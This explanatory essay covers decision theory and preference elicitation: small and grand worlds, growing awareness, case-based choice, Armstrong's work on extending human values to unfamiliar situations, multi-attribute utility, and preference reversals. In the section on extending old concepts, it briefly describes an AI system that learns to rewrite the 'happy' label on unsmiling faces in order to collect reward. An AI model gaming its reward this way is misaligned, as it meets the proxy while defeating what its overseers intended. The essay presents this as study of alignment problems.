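R, S and T all pay $5 on average. If the draws are independent, R pays more than S in five of the nine possible combinations, as does S against T and T against R. Someone who chose only by which option was more likely to pay more would therefore choose R over S, S over T and T over R. An adviser couldn't use this rule to pick the best of the three, but it may still help a forecaster predict which option people choose from each pair.

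A theory can help even when it is partly wrong. *Teaching Economics to the Machines* takes the method Bourgin and colleagues used with BEAST and applies it to the prices of options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell something later at an agreed price. A network trained first on data generated by an economic model and then on real prices predicted much better than the economic model or a network trained only on real prices. The study is about markets, not one person's preferences, but here too the theory gave the network a starting point that real data could correct.

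A structured model is useful because it links options people have faced to options they haven't. Expected utility and prospect theory both do this for prizes and probabilities, whereas a random forest has to learn the link from examples. More varied examples reduce a theory's advantage. The letting agent could learn more about Nadia's dislike of travel from six flats with travel times ranging from ten minutes to two hours than from sixty flats that are all half an hour away.

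A wider range of flats wouldn't help the agent predict the choices of a different client, or of Nadia herself if she started choosing in a hurry. BEAST and the neural networks all failed when moved between the laboratory and the website because people behaved differently in the two settings, and Thomas and colleagues needed choices from the website to correct for the difference. If the agent's clients change, he should ask the new ones a few questions before relying on a model of the old ones, even if it has predicted well so far.

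## What happens when a new situation does not fit the old description?

Suppose Nadia's employer tells her to come in only two days a week. The agent's utility function treats an extra minute of commuting each way as equivalent to £2 a week in rent, but he chose that figure when she travelled on five days. If she minds the total time she spends travelling, an extra minute is now equivalent to 80p a week. Flat D's rent is £220 and its commute is equivalent to £40, a total of £260. Flat B's rent is £240 and its commute is equivalent to £24, a total of £264. She now prefers D to B, although she told the agent she preferred B.

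Nadia's answer was true when she gave it. The agent never recorded how many days she travelled because the number was the same for every flat, so asking her more about rent or travel time could not have revealed the omission. She also needs room for a desk now, which his model leaves out.

### Small worlds and grand worlds

In Leonard Savage's theory, an option assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. Savage (1972) illustrates this in *Foundations of Statistics* with an omelette. Five good eggs are already in a bowl, and the cook must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

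| Option | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

A table like this describes a small world, which leaves out distinctions that a fuller description would make. The grand world includes every distinction the cook could care about.

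Savage gives no utilities, but some invented ones show how much the difference can matter. Suppose a six-egg omelette is worth 6 to the cook, a five-egg omelette 5 and no omelette 0. Washing a saucer costs her 0.2, throwing away a good egg costs her 0.5, and she thinks there is a 5% chance that the egg is rotten. The expected utilities are:

- bowl: 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 0 = 5.70;
- saucer: 0.95 × 5.8 + 0.05 × 4.8 = 5.75;
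- throwing it away: 0.95 × 4.5 + 0.05 × 5 = 4.525.

She prefers the saucer, and her preferences satisfy every axiom of expected utility.

But, as Savage points out, she might not know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelette. His remedy is to split each state in two, according to the answer. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that the omelette would survive and be as good as one made with five eggs. Breaking the egg into the bowl is then worth

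0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × (0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 0) = 5.80,

so she prefers the bowl. Any chance above 20% would have reversed her preference. Her tastes are the same, and so is her opinion of the egg. The first table treated a ruined omelette as the certain result of a rotten egg in the bowl, and the finer description turns it into a gamble. No check for circles or for violations of independence could have revealed this.

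People have to pick small worlds, even though it might seem safer always to work in the grand world. Savage discusses this using the proverbs "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". Someone who took the first to its extreme would make only one decision in her life, a plan for every situation that could ever arise. Savage calls this ridiculous because it is far beyond human powers, and he thinks that even planning a picnic this way is too hard. He says he can't state general criteria for picking small worlds well.

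The grand world faces other objections. In *Rationality of Belief*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2004) argue that a theory that starts with probabilities for every possible state can't explain how anyone forms those probabilities, and that consistency alone doesn't separate rational beliefs from irrational ones. A full description would also make old choices useless for predicting new ones, as happened when we split Nadia's four flats into twelve options.

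### When should we trust a small-world preference?

Ken Binmore's *Making decisions in large worlds* defines a small world as one in which a person can always look before she leaps, and a large world as one in which there are some bridges she can't cross until she comes to them. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) argues that Savage meant his theory only for small worlds, and that economists who apply it everywhere are like people who use Euclid's geometry for the whole Earth. The angles of a triangle drawn in a field add up to 180 degrees, as nearly as anyone can measure. But a triangle that joins the North Pole to two points on the equator, a quarter of the way round from each other, has three right angles, which add up to 270 degrees.

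Savage calls it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to take the first proverb to extremes, though he still thinks the proverb is the right principle to study. Binmore reads these words more broadly, as Savage's verdict on using the theory in a large world. The practical advice is much the same, since Savage expects people to apply the principle within small worlds.

On Binmore's reading, a person has to do a lot of work before the axioms apply to her. She imagines each course of events she might live through and asks what she would then believe. Her answers will probably conflict, so she adjusts them until they are consistent, giving more weight to those she trusts more. Savage revised his own answers to the Allais choices when he learned that they were inconsistent. Someone who has finished this work has already considered every surprise, so her consistency reflects everything she knows.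 In a large world she can't finish it, so consistency is worth less. Physicists, for example, keep both quantum theory and relativity, which conflict where they overlap, because each predicts accurately in its own domain.

Experiments give this view some support. When an urn holds 10 red balls and 20 that are black or white in an unknown proportion, people usually prefer a bet on red to a bet on black. Most researchers count this as a failure of Savage's theory. Binmore cites three studies that found little of this tendency when the experimenters made the problem more like a small world, above all by giving people less reason to suspect that the draw was being manipulated. Even then, expected utility seems to do reasonably well only if researchers first exclude people who fail some other test of rationality. The theory therefore has to be limited to certain kinds of people as well as certain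 kinds of problem.

Shafer (1986) goes further in *Savage Revisited*. He thinks people construct both their preferences and the small worlds in which they form them. He sees an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy, which compares a person's decision with a gambler's in a game of pure chance. The comparison is sometimes convincing, but in other cases a different argument is better. If Shafer is right, the cook had no preference between bowl and saucer until she described the problem in some way, so the finer table didn't uncover a preference she already had.

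Under the philosopher James Joyce's stricter test, a person should rely on a small-world preference only if she expects to keep it when she describes the decision more fully. The cook can apply this test to distinctions she can think of. She has no reason to expect the colour of the bowl to change her mind, but she should consider whether one bad egg would. On Shafer's view, it is harder to see what she would be predicting, because the preference she would have under the fuller description doesn't exist yet. Neither view gives her a way to handle a distinction she has never thought of.

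### Discovering new possibilities

Decision theorists use the term "unawareness" for never having considered a possibility, as distinct from thinking it won't happen. *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich, 2018) gives the example of a planner choosing a site for a nuclear power plant on an island. He may not think of a tsunami at all, or he may think of one without distinguishing between a wave from the east and a wave from the west.

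Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø published a theory of growing awareness in 2013. In ordinary Bayesian learning, new evidence rules out some states and the person scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. In Karni and Vierø's "reverse Bayesianism", she discovers new states and scales down the probabilities of the old ones in proportion. Suppose the planner gives an earthquake a 2% chance, a fire 4% and no accident 94%. He then learns about tsunamis and gives them 10%. The other chances fall to 1.8%, 3.6% and 84.6%, so he still thinks a fire is twice as likely as an earthquake. The theory doesn't determine how likely he should think a tsunami is.

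Dietrich extends this approach to changes in how a person describes outcomes. He proves that six axioms hold exactly when she maximises expected utility and revises her model by three rules:

1. The utilities of outcomes she still describes in the same way change only in their zero and unit.
2. The probabilities of events she still describes in the same way all change in the same proportion.
3. Enough probabilities never change, because they represent objective risks.

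The first rule keeps her ranking of lotteries over the old outcomes unchanged, and the second preserves her view of which old events are more likely. If an outcome splits in two, as when the planner realises that "cheap electricity" can come with or without public anxiety, the rules don't determine how to value the parts.

Both theories also keep some old rankings of options. If the planner preferred the northern site to the southern one, and a tsunami would have the same result at either, he still prefers the northern site, because the new state adds the same amount to both. But if the northern site is on a low beach, his preference may reverse. Although the theories preserve his judgments about the old possibilities, those judgments may not settle the choice he faces.

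Binmore suggests another rule for the period just after a surprise. Old events keep their probabilities, and new ones get only an upper and a lower limit. Suppose Nadia thinks there is a 30% chance that her landlord won't renew her lease, and then realises that he might refuse because he wants to sell the building. This is part of the event she had already considered, so its probability could be anything from 0 to 30%. Binmore evaluates bets on such events with an average of the two limits. With equal weights, an ordinary average gives 15%, but the geometric mean, which he finds more attractive, gives zero.

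Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, ask when the best choice in the small world would also be part of the best plan in the larger one. They find two conditions that together guarantee it. The first concerns utility. Let u₁ be the utility of the results a person has considered and u₂ the utility of those she hasn't. Her overall utility must have the form

u = u₁ + u₂ + k u₁u₂

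for some constant k, with 1 + k u₁ and 1 + k u₂ always positive. The second is that the events she has considered must be independent of those she hasn't. If k is zero, so that the two utilities simply add up, the first condition is enough.

Ruth's investments show why independence matters. Suppose gaining c thousand dollars has utility 1 − 2^(−c/10) for her, so each further $10,000 is worth half as much as the one before. This function meets the first condition, with k = −1. She maximises expected utility by making the average of 2^(−c/10) as small as possible. Some shares have a 75% chance of gaining her $10,000 and a 25% chance of losing her $10,000. The average is

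0.75 × ½ + 0.25 × 2 = 0.875,

compared with 1 if she does nothing, so she buys them.

Then she realises the shares are in the company she works for. If they fall, she will also lose her job, which would cost her $20,000. Without the shares the average is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.75. With them it is 0.75 × ½ + 0.25 × 8 = 2.375, which is worse, so she should not buy. If she had the same 25% chance of losing her job for reasons unrelated to the shares, the average with the shares would be 0.875 × 1.75 ≈ 1.53, so she should still buy.

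Grant and Quiggin describe their conditions as quite stringent. Telling someone about possibilities she has overlooked may improve her choice if the conditions fail, but only gives her more to think about if they hold. They also mention Robert Bordley and Gordon Hazen's result that, if the conditions fail, a person who maximises expected utility in the large world can seem to violate expected utility theory in the small one. So if a client's choices break the independence axiom, the analyst's model may have left out something the client was taking into account.

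### Choosing by similarity

Theories of growing awareness still ask a person to list states and consequences, and to keep revising the list. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions*, do without the list. They want a formal theory of reasoning by analogy, which they trace back at least to David Hume. A person remembers past cases, each consisting of a problem q, the option a that she chose and the result r. Faced with a new problem p, she scores each option by

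U(a) = Σ s(p, q) u(r),

where s(p, q) is the similarity of the two problems, u(r) is how good the result was, and the sum runs over the cases in which she chose a.

Suppose Nadia is choosing between another flat and a houseboat. She remembers two flats. The first suited her well, with a result worth 3, and her situation then was much like the present one, with a similarity of 0.8. The second was a disappointment worth −2, in circumstances with a similarity of 0.5. Renting a flat scores

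0.8 × 3 + 0.5 × (−2) = 1.4.

She has never lived on a houseboat, so she has no experiences of one to add up, and its score is 0. She takes the flat. If her past experiences of flats had added up to a negative score, she would have tried the houseboat, so zero works as her standard for a good enough result.

A tent would also score 0, which seems wrong. A variant of the theory therefore compares options as well as problems. If Nadia once spent a happy month in a caravan, worth 5, and gives that case a similarity of 0.4 to living on a houseboat now, the houseboat scores 2 and she prefers it. If the similarity were 0.2, the houseboat would score 1 and she would take the flat.

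Since each option gets a number, Nadia's ranking is always complete and transitive for a given problem and set of memories. Gilboa and Schmeidler claim only that their theory describes many situations more naturally than expected utility does, not that it is more realistic. It suits the houseboat well, because she would struggle to list everything that could happen on one.

But the theory depends on using the right similarity function. If she judges similarity by the length of the journey alone, she will treat her old five-day week and her new two-day week as the same problem, and repeat the agent's mistake. Dividing each option's score by its total similarity gives a version very close to kernel regression, one of the flexible methods Andrews and colleagues used to predict the value of lotteries. This version also depends on measuring similarity in the right way. Gilboa and Schmeidler discuss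 how people learn what counts as similar, but admit that they have no profound results on the more interesting questions about learning.

### When choices, words and regrets disagree

Even an analyst with a good description of the new situation may not know which evidence about a person to trust there. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in 2018 when asking how an AI system could work out what someone values. The system could look at what the person chooses, says they want or regrets. It could also follow an explicit procedure such as "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal to work out roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

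These methods measure different things, so we need some reason to expect them to agree. Armstrong argues that they roughly agree in everyday life. Someone who regrets a holiday will usually complain about it and go elsewhere next year. He compares this to a town where every day has either bright sun or a snowstorm. Air pressure, wind speed, cloud cover and temperature measure different things, but in that town you can tell the weather from any one of them. Once there are rainstorms or mild cloudy days, the four no longer agree.

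Armstrong expects powerful AI systems to take people into conditions as unfamiliar as rain would be in that town. We would even want some of these changes, such as a world without absolute poverty. People's choices, stated preferences and regrets might then all conflict. Armstrong thinks it is a mistake to ask which of them to follow, because we had reason to trust them only in conditions where they agreed. We would need another method to pick the one that best matches what people value, and that requires a theory of what human values are.

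The indicators also fail in ordinary situations. In 1919 some Chicago White Sox players were trying to lose, so a model that assumed they wanted to win would have misread their play. People in court don't always say what they think, and people pay to be frightened at the cinema. We usually recognise such cases, but nobody has a precise rule for identifying them, and people disagree about particular ones. Armstrong points out that some economists deny that mental illness exists, so they would accept choices as evidence of a person's preferences that a psychiatrist would discount. He thinks that repeatedly patching each method with human judgement would never produce a safe goal for an AI system.

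His conclusion is too strong for some purposes. An analyst who only wants to forecast what people will do can test each indicator against their behaviour, and doesn't need to know what they really value. The argument is stronger for an adviser or a system that acts on someone's behalf, since neither can treat the person's behaviour as the final test.

A commenter objected that idealised people could settle the matter. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had proposed simulating a group of humans in an ideal environment and having them work out, as well as they can, what human values are. The commenter asked how we could do any better if their answer didn't match our values. Armstrong replied that we can already describe ways the scheme can fail. Social pressure might lead the group astray, or the strange environment might change its members for the worse. If we can say what it would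 mean for the group to get our values wrong, then we can't define our values as whatever the group concludes.

Another commenter answered that the simulated people could think of those failures too, and could close off part of the process and inspect it from outside. Armstrong called this an almost fully general counterargument, because any problem can be left to wiser versions of ourselves. He didn't trust them to notice every problem, or to notice it before altering themselves. He also thought we understand the pressures on us now much better than the pressures on simulated successors, and agree more with our present values than with theirs. He would therefore work on questions about values early and leave technical problems to the successors.

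Armstrong has a good case against defining values as whatever the group concludes. But the commenters never needed a definition, only a method better than the alternatives. His own theory would also come from people deliberating under social pressure, and he can't offer a way to check it without relying on somebody's judgement.

### Avoiding strange situations

A later example from Armstrong shows how hard it can be to say what someone would prefer in a situation far from their own. A rich man says that if he were poor, he would save. In fact, poverty would make him spend what he had. A system that follows what he says now could leave him poor and bound by a plan he has come to hate, but following the preference he would develop means acting on one he doesn't have and may never have. That preference might also depend on whether he became poor through illness, drinking or a bad investment.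 A system that could influence how he became poor could therefore also influence which preference it would later have to satisfy.

In *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* (2019), Armstrong suggests a way to avoid some of these problems. By "distant" he means morally unfamiliar. A world with a species of willing slaves is distant in this sense, while a future with spaceships and today's morality is not. Our objection to slavery relies on things that normally occur together, such as force, misery and the wish to be free, and in that world they no longer do. He proposes an automatic penalty for situations that separate the things a strong preference relies on.

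The penalty applies to entering the situation. Once willing slaves exist, there may be no point in freeing them, just as refusing to eat Douglas Adams's fictional cow, which wants to be eaten, seems no kinder than eating it. But Armstrong thinks it is better to build robots without consciousness than to create willing slaves, and better to grow meat in a vat than to breed animals like the cow.

One commenter argued that the rule follows from how errors affect choices. Suppose a model correctly values a familiar option at 5. Ten distant options are each worth 0, but the model overrates or underrates each by 10 with equal probability. The chance that it overrates at least one is 1,023 in 1,024. If it does, anyone who picks the option with the highest score will choose a distant one that looks worth 10 but is worth 0. If the model instead underrates an excellent distant option, the person only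 misses an opportunity. Four years later, Armstrong said he believed he agreed.

Another commenter questioned whether the rule should favour the way things are now. If everyone were happier than we are but couldn't conceive of liberty, would we have to make them more like us? Armstrong replied that he was trying to work out the values of actual people, so he gives their present values a special place. He also lets other considerations outweigh the penalty. For example, many people's earlier ideas about sex and gender have broken down in recent decades, and on reflection they may be content with the result. Without this exception, the rule would have counted against a good deal of moral progress.

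### Extending old concepts

Avoidance doesn't help once the new situation has occurred, and Armstrong's later work is about how to extend a concept to it. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview, he uses "model splintering" for what happens when the features behind a goal break down, and "concept extrapolation" for extending the goal to the new conditions. Sometimes the extension is obvious, since a car in a new colour is still a car, but there can be several candidates. For example, the everyday idea of temperature was extended one way in physics, which defines it through energy and entropy, and another way in the study of how warm people feel.

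Armstrong gives the example of an AI system trained on pictures of people. The pictures of smiling people have the word "happy" written on them, the others have "sad", and the system gets a reward for the happy ones. When it later becomes able to change the writing, it produces unsmiling faces labelled "happy". The smile and the word always appeared together in training, so the data fitted both the goal of producing smiles and the goal of producing the word. Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, has published a test in which a system has to notice that such features no longer occur together and propose more than one interpretation of its goal.

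Far too many features could fit the old examples. Suppose every training picture shows either a zero above a zero or a one above a one. A program could classify these pictures by the top digit, the bottom digit, or the upper left curve of either. New pictures without labels narrow the choice. If some show a zero above a one, but none combines half a zero with half a one, only the choice between the top and bottom digits matters in practice. The new pictures reveal which features no longer occur together, but not which of them the goal should follow.

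Nadia's agent is in the same position. While she travelled on five days a week, minutes each way and total travelling time always rose together. Under the new timetable, one can rise without the other. If she minds living far from work, however rarely she travels, an extra minute each way still counts for £2 a week and she still prefers B to D. If she minds the total time, she prefers D. Both models fit all her old answers but now predict different choices, and the agent can detect this.

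Armstrong doesn't think there is a true essence of human value that would always pick out the right candidate. He told AXRP that no theory shows that extending values must succeed or must fail, and that we mostly have to find out by experiment. His mathematical framework is so general that he can easily build toy examples of either result. He cites as a success the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which went well beyond what the phrase's writers intended. Most readers today would agree, but they judge the extension by values that it helped to form.

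More recently, Armstrong has argued that people extend their values by a largely unconscious skill that current AI systems lack. People notice that a situation is unfamiliar, pick out the features that matter, and then weigh them. He thinks large language models are good at the weighing but depend on someone else to describe the situation. He tested this with the story in which Diogenes mocks Plato's definition of a human as a "featherless biped" by holding up a plucked chicken. Armstrong described the chicken to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 as a small, pale, stupid fellow whom Diogenes was gripping by the neck. The model called the fellow human and did not raise the possibility that he was a chicken.

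This is a single trial, and a commenter objected that the model had only a few words to go on, whereas Plato's audience could see the bird. A person who heard the same description might also have been fooled. But a preference model always has this limitation, since it works only with the features somebody chose to record. The agent learns that something is missing if he predicts that Nadia will choose flat D and she chooses B. But if he signs a lease on D in her name, she may get used to it and never find out that she would have been happier in B.

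## How can preferences be elicited so that the model extends?

The agent's model failed when Nadia's working week changed because he had never asked what she disliked about commuting. Decision analysts try to ask such questions before they fit a formula. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the standard procedure in their textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, and Panchal, in *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, divides it into five steps:

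1. Explain the terms and ideas to the client.
2. Find out which features of the options she values independently of the others.
3. Work out her utility for each feature on its own.
4. Work out how much weight each feature gets.
5. Check the answers for consistency, and go back if they conflict.

Somebody first has to list the features. Panchal's example is a fire department choosing how to deploy its vehicles. The department wants to prevent deaths, injuries, damage and anxiety, but the model describes each policy by how many minutes the first three engines and the first two ladder trucks take to arrive. These times stand in for the department's aims, just as minutes each way stood in for the time Nadia spends travelling. If the link between arrival times and lives saved changes, the old utilities will mislead the department.

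### Standard gambles

The usual way to measure a utility is the standard gamble, the question the traveller answered about Bangkok. Suppose the agent considers only rents from £210 to £270 and commutes from 20 to 50 minutes. If Nadia finds a £210 flat with a 50-minute commute exactly as good as a 60% chance of the best combination and a 40% chance of the worst, that flat has utility 0.6.

With ten rents and ten commutes, he would need 98 such answers. Analysts avoid this by measuring one feature at a time and fitting a curve. Suppose a fire officer finds a ladder truck that arrives in 4.5 minutes exactly as good as an even chance of 1 or 7 minutes. With a utility of 0 for no delay and −1 for 20 minutes, Panchal fits

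u(t) = 0.0998 (1 − e^(0.12t)).

This makes the twentieth minute almost ten times as bad as the first, although the officer answered only one question, about delays of 1 to 7 minutes. The analyst can check the curve by asking about longer delays. The curve implies that an even chance of 10 or 20 minutes is as good as 16.4 minutes for certain. If the officer says 15 instead, the analyst should change the curve before using it on slow responses.

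Standard gambles also assume that people weigh probabilities correctly. Suppose someone distorts probabilities by the prospect-theory formula under which a 5% chance counts as 19%. If an outcome has utility 0.7 for her, she will ask for an 84% chance of the best outcome in exchange, and the analyst will record the utility as 0.84. Questions that don't involve chance, such as how much extra rent she would pay for a shorter journey, provide a check on this distortion.

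### When utilities can be added up

Nadia's first utility function simply added a score for rent to a score for commuting. Three conditions, each stronger than the one before, bear on whether this is right:

- Preferential independence: the length of the commute never changes how she ranks different rents.
- Utility independence: the length of the commute never changes how she ranks lotteries over rents.
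- Additive independence: if both are uncertain, she cares only about the chances of each rent and of each commute, and not about which rent comes with which commute.

To test utility independence, the agent can fix the commute at 20 minutes and ask her what guaranteed rent she would find as good as an even chance of £210 or £270. He then asks again with the commute fixed at 50 minutes. If her answer changes, the condition fails. He also has to run the test with the rent fixed and the commute uncertain.

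Keeney and Raiffa's result is that a utility function for lotteries can take the form of a sum if and only if additive independence holds. The test for rent and commute uses two coin tosses:

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | £210 and 20 minutes | £270 and 50 minutes |
| Mixed | £210 and 50 minutes | £270 and 20 minutes |

Both lotteries give an even chance of each rent and an even chance of each commute. If Nadia's utility for an apartment is her utility for the rent plus her utility for the commute, she must be indifferent between the lotteries. But she may well prefer the mixed lottery, because a high rent and a long commute together would leave her short of both money and time.

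If she fails this test but each feature is utility independent of the other, the function needs only one more term. Let r be her utility for the rent and c her utility for the commute, each running from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best. Then

u = k₁r + k₂c + (1 − k₁ − k₂)rc.

Suppose k₁ is 0.6 and k₂ is 0.7, so the last term is −0.3rc. The matched lottery has an expected utility of 0.5 and the mixed one 0.65.

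Suppose the agent assumes a sum and asks only one standard gamble, from which he learns that the cheap, distant flat is worth 0.6. The weights in a sum have to add up to 1, so he concludes that the expensive flat close to work is worth 0.4, and signs the lease on the distant one. A redundant question about the expensive flat would have revealed the mistake, because she would have answered 0.7, and 0.6 and 0.7 add up to 1.3 instead of 1.

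A different sum could still have ranked the flats correctly. For any r and c, the function above puts flats in the same order as

−ln(1 − 3r/7) − ln(1 − c/2),

which has one term for rent and one for commuting. The agent can use this sum to choose between flats whose rents and commutes are certain, but not between lotteries. His mistake was to use an answer about a gamble as a weight in a sum that didn't fit her attitude to gambles. *A simple trade-off condition for additive multiattribute utility* (1997) offers an alternative test without lotteries. If the function is already known to have a multiplicative form, two trade-off judgements show whether it reduces to a sum, however many features there are.

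The fire department shows how much the extra term can matter. Its utility function gives the ladder trucks a weight of 0.24, the engines 0.16, and the extra term the remaining 0.6, which applies only when both are late. A delay to the ladders is therefore 3.5 times as bad when the engines are at their slowest as when they arrive immediately. A sum with only the first two weights would give the worst case a utility of −0.4 instead of −1. It would match the officers' answers when only one type of vehicle is late, but badly underrate the danger when both are.

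### When one preference depends on another feature

Sometimes no sum of separate scores can represent a person's preferences, even without lotteries. In *Preference Handling*, Brafman and Domshlak describe a car buyer who always prefers a cheaper car of the same brand. Among cheap cars he prefers a Toyota to a BMW, but among expensive cars he prefers the BMW. A sum gives each brand a single score, so the score for "Toyota" would have to be both higher and lower than the score for "BMW".

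A conditional preference network, or CP-net, can record his preferences directly. Each feature has a table that gives the buyer's preferences over its values, other things being equal. If those preferences depend on another feature, an arrow runs from that feature to the table. Here an arrow runs from price to brand, and three statements are enough:

- cheap over expensive;
- if the car is cheap, Toyota over BMW;
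- if it is expensive, BMW over Toyota.

They imply a complete ranking, with the cheap Toyota first, then the cheap BMW, the expensive BMW and the expensive Toyota.

A CP-net usually leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. In another of Brafman and Domshlak's examples, a buyer prefers a BMW if the mechanical inspection was good and a Toyota if it was bad, whatever the mileage. Suppose he also prefers a good inspection to a bad one, and low mileage to high. These four statements rank 22 of the 28 pairs among eight possible cars. The other six pairs involve a trade-off, such as low mileage with a bad inspection against high mileage with a good one, and the network doesn't record how much either feature matters.

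Accepting these gaps is reasonable on a shopping site, where, as Brafman and Domshlak note, people won't spend much time answering questions. A decision analyst with a patient client can fill the gaps with trade-off questions. If the arrows don't form a loop, the statements can't contradict each other, and they apply to every car with the listed features, including cars the buyer has never seen.

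### Choosing before the answers are complete

An agent can also act without knowing a person's preferences completely. Nadia's three answers are consistent with any price between £1 and £3 for an extra minute of commuting. The agent can keep the whole set of utility functions in that range instead of guessing £2, and look for a flat that wouldn't be a very bad choice under any of them.

The regret of an option, under a given utility function, is how far it falls short of the best option. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose flat A is still available, and two cheaper flats, G and H, come up further out. Each total in the table is the weekly rent plus the cost of the commute.

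| Flat | Rent and commute | Total at £1 a minute | Total at £3 a minute | Regret at £1 | Regret at £3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £210, 40 minutes | £250 | £330 | £60 | £0 | £60 |
| G | £125, 85 minutes | £210 | £380 | £20 | £50 | £50 |
| H | £75, 115 minutes | £190 | £420 | £0 | £90 | £90 |

The gap between any two totals changes linearly with the price of a minute, so the largest regret is always at one end of the range. The agent should choose G. If he had guessed £2 a minute, he would have chosen A.

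He can use the same calculation to choose a useful question, which here is whether Nadia prefers A or G. She is indifferent between them if a minute is worth about £1.89 to her. If she prefers A, then A is the best of the three options at every remaining price, and the regret is zero. If she prefers G, the price is between £1 and £1.89, and H becomes the safest choice, with a largest regret of less than £7, down from £50 before she answered.

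The choice under minimax regret can change when another option disappears or when regret is measured in a different unit. If H goes off the market, the largest regrets become £40 for A and £50 for G, so the agent should switch from G to A, although neither flat has changed. With only A and G available, the £50 regret for G arises when a minute is worth £3, so it amounts to about 17 minutes. The £40 regret for A arises when a minute is worth £1, so it amounts to 40 minutes. An agent that measures regret in minutes would therefore choose G instead of A. The rule is thus a poor guide to what Nadia prefers, and is best used for finding the next question or making a decision that can't wait.

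### Preference reversals

So far the answers have been incomplete but consistent. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that two standard ways of asking can give opposite answers. They paired bets with similar average winnings, such as these:

- a safer bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1;
- a riskier bet, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

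The averages are $3.95 and $3.94. In their first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in six such pairs, and later stated the lowest price they would accept for each bet. Every time they had chosen the safer bet, 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the riskier one. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 students never made it. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that careful procedures and real money would remove the effect, but it persisted in experiments they published in 1979.

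Suppose a student chooses a safer bet over a riskier one, but prices the safer bet at $3.50 and the riskier bet at $5. If the prices are her certainty equivalents, she ranks the safer bet above the riskier one, the riskier one equal to $5, $5 above $3.50, and $3.50 equal to the safer bet. These rankings form a cycle, so no complete and transitive ranking extends her answers. An analyst who had asked only for choices would recommend the safer bet, and one who had asked only for prices would recommend the riskier one, even though each would have a consistent model.

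In 1990, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman looked for the cause by also having people choose between each bet and a sum of money. They traced only about a tenth of the reversals to circular choices. Most occurred because people priced the riskier bet too high. A likely reason is that a question about dollars draws attention to the $16 prize, while a choice draws attention to the chance of winning.

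Slovic and others concluded that people often construct their preferences when asked for them, and that the form of the question affects what they construct. Bell and colleagues hold a similar view, as does Shafer. Preference reversals are good evidence that answers depend on the question, but we would also expect them if people had stable preferences and the method of asking biased their answers. An analyst can correct for that bias if the client has a stable preference, but otherwise she can only help the client form one that the client will stand by.

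### Noise, context and the decision process

The simplest remedy is to treat conflicting answers as random mistakes. In the Bradley–Terry model, which allows any number of options, the chance that a person chooses an option is proportional to e^(βf), where f is the option's utility and a larger β means less noise. This works if errors go in all directions, but random error can't explain why so many students reversed their preferences in the same direction.

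Bradley–Terry also can't explain why adding a worse option makes a similar, better one more popular. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues) gives a made-up example in which 70% of people choose a trip to Paris and 30% a trip to London, both with free coffee. When the same London trip without coffee is added, 40% choose London with coffee. Under Bradley–Terry, a third option draws people from the first two in proportion to their shares, so London with coffee could never rise above 30%.

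The paper, from the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, uses a theory in which people have stable utilities but can't calculate them exactly, so they combine a rough estimate of each option's value with rough comparisons of the options' features. When someone notices that one London trip clearly beats the other, they take this as evidence that the trip is good and raise their estimate of its value. De Peuter and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate this theory quickly enough to fit it to people's choices.

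One of their tests used judgements about which of two voting districts was more compact. They first predicted hidden answers of the same kind, then used the fitted utilities to rank six larger sets of districts and compared the results with rankings that other researchers had collected separately. In a rival model, the linear context logit, the weight of each feature depends on the average features of the options on offer.

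| Model | Error on hidden paired choices | Agreement with separate rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 3,432 | 0.16 |
| Linear context logit | 3,305 | 0.29 |
| De Peuter and colleagues' model | 3,371 | 0.62 |
| Their model combined with the context logit | 3,276 | 0.53 |

An agreement of 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. If there are no ties, 0.16 means about 58% of pairs are in the same order, and 0.62 means about 81%. The context logit predicted the hidden choices better than De Peuter and colleagues' model, but its utilities agreed much less with the rankings. An analyst who tested the two models only on more paired choices would have picked the one that extended worse to a different kind of question.

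This test used only six sets of rankings, though, and De Peuter and colleagues' model was fitted using prior knowledge about plausible parameter values, whereas the context logit was fitted with only a general penalty for complexity. The context logit was best at predicting choices between hypothetical cars. The case for De Peuter and colleagues' model is stronger when there are few answers to learn from. In a simulated interview using real answers from 75 people about rented property, it predicted each person's remaining choices better than the context logit or Bradley–Terry at every stage, up to 25 questions.

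Another approach is to model the steps a person goes through to make a choice. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) assume that people first simplify each feature and then compare the options. In the two studies in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, 15 and 40 people chose which of two patients should get a kidney. The model averaged 90% accuracy in both studies on answers held out from training. Logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, averaged 90% and 89%.

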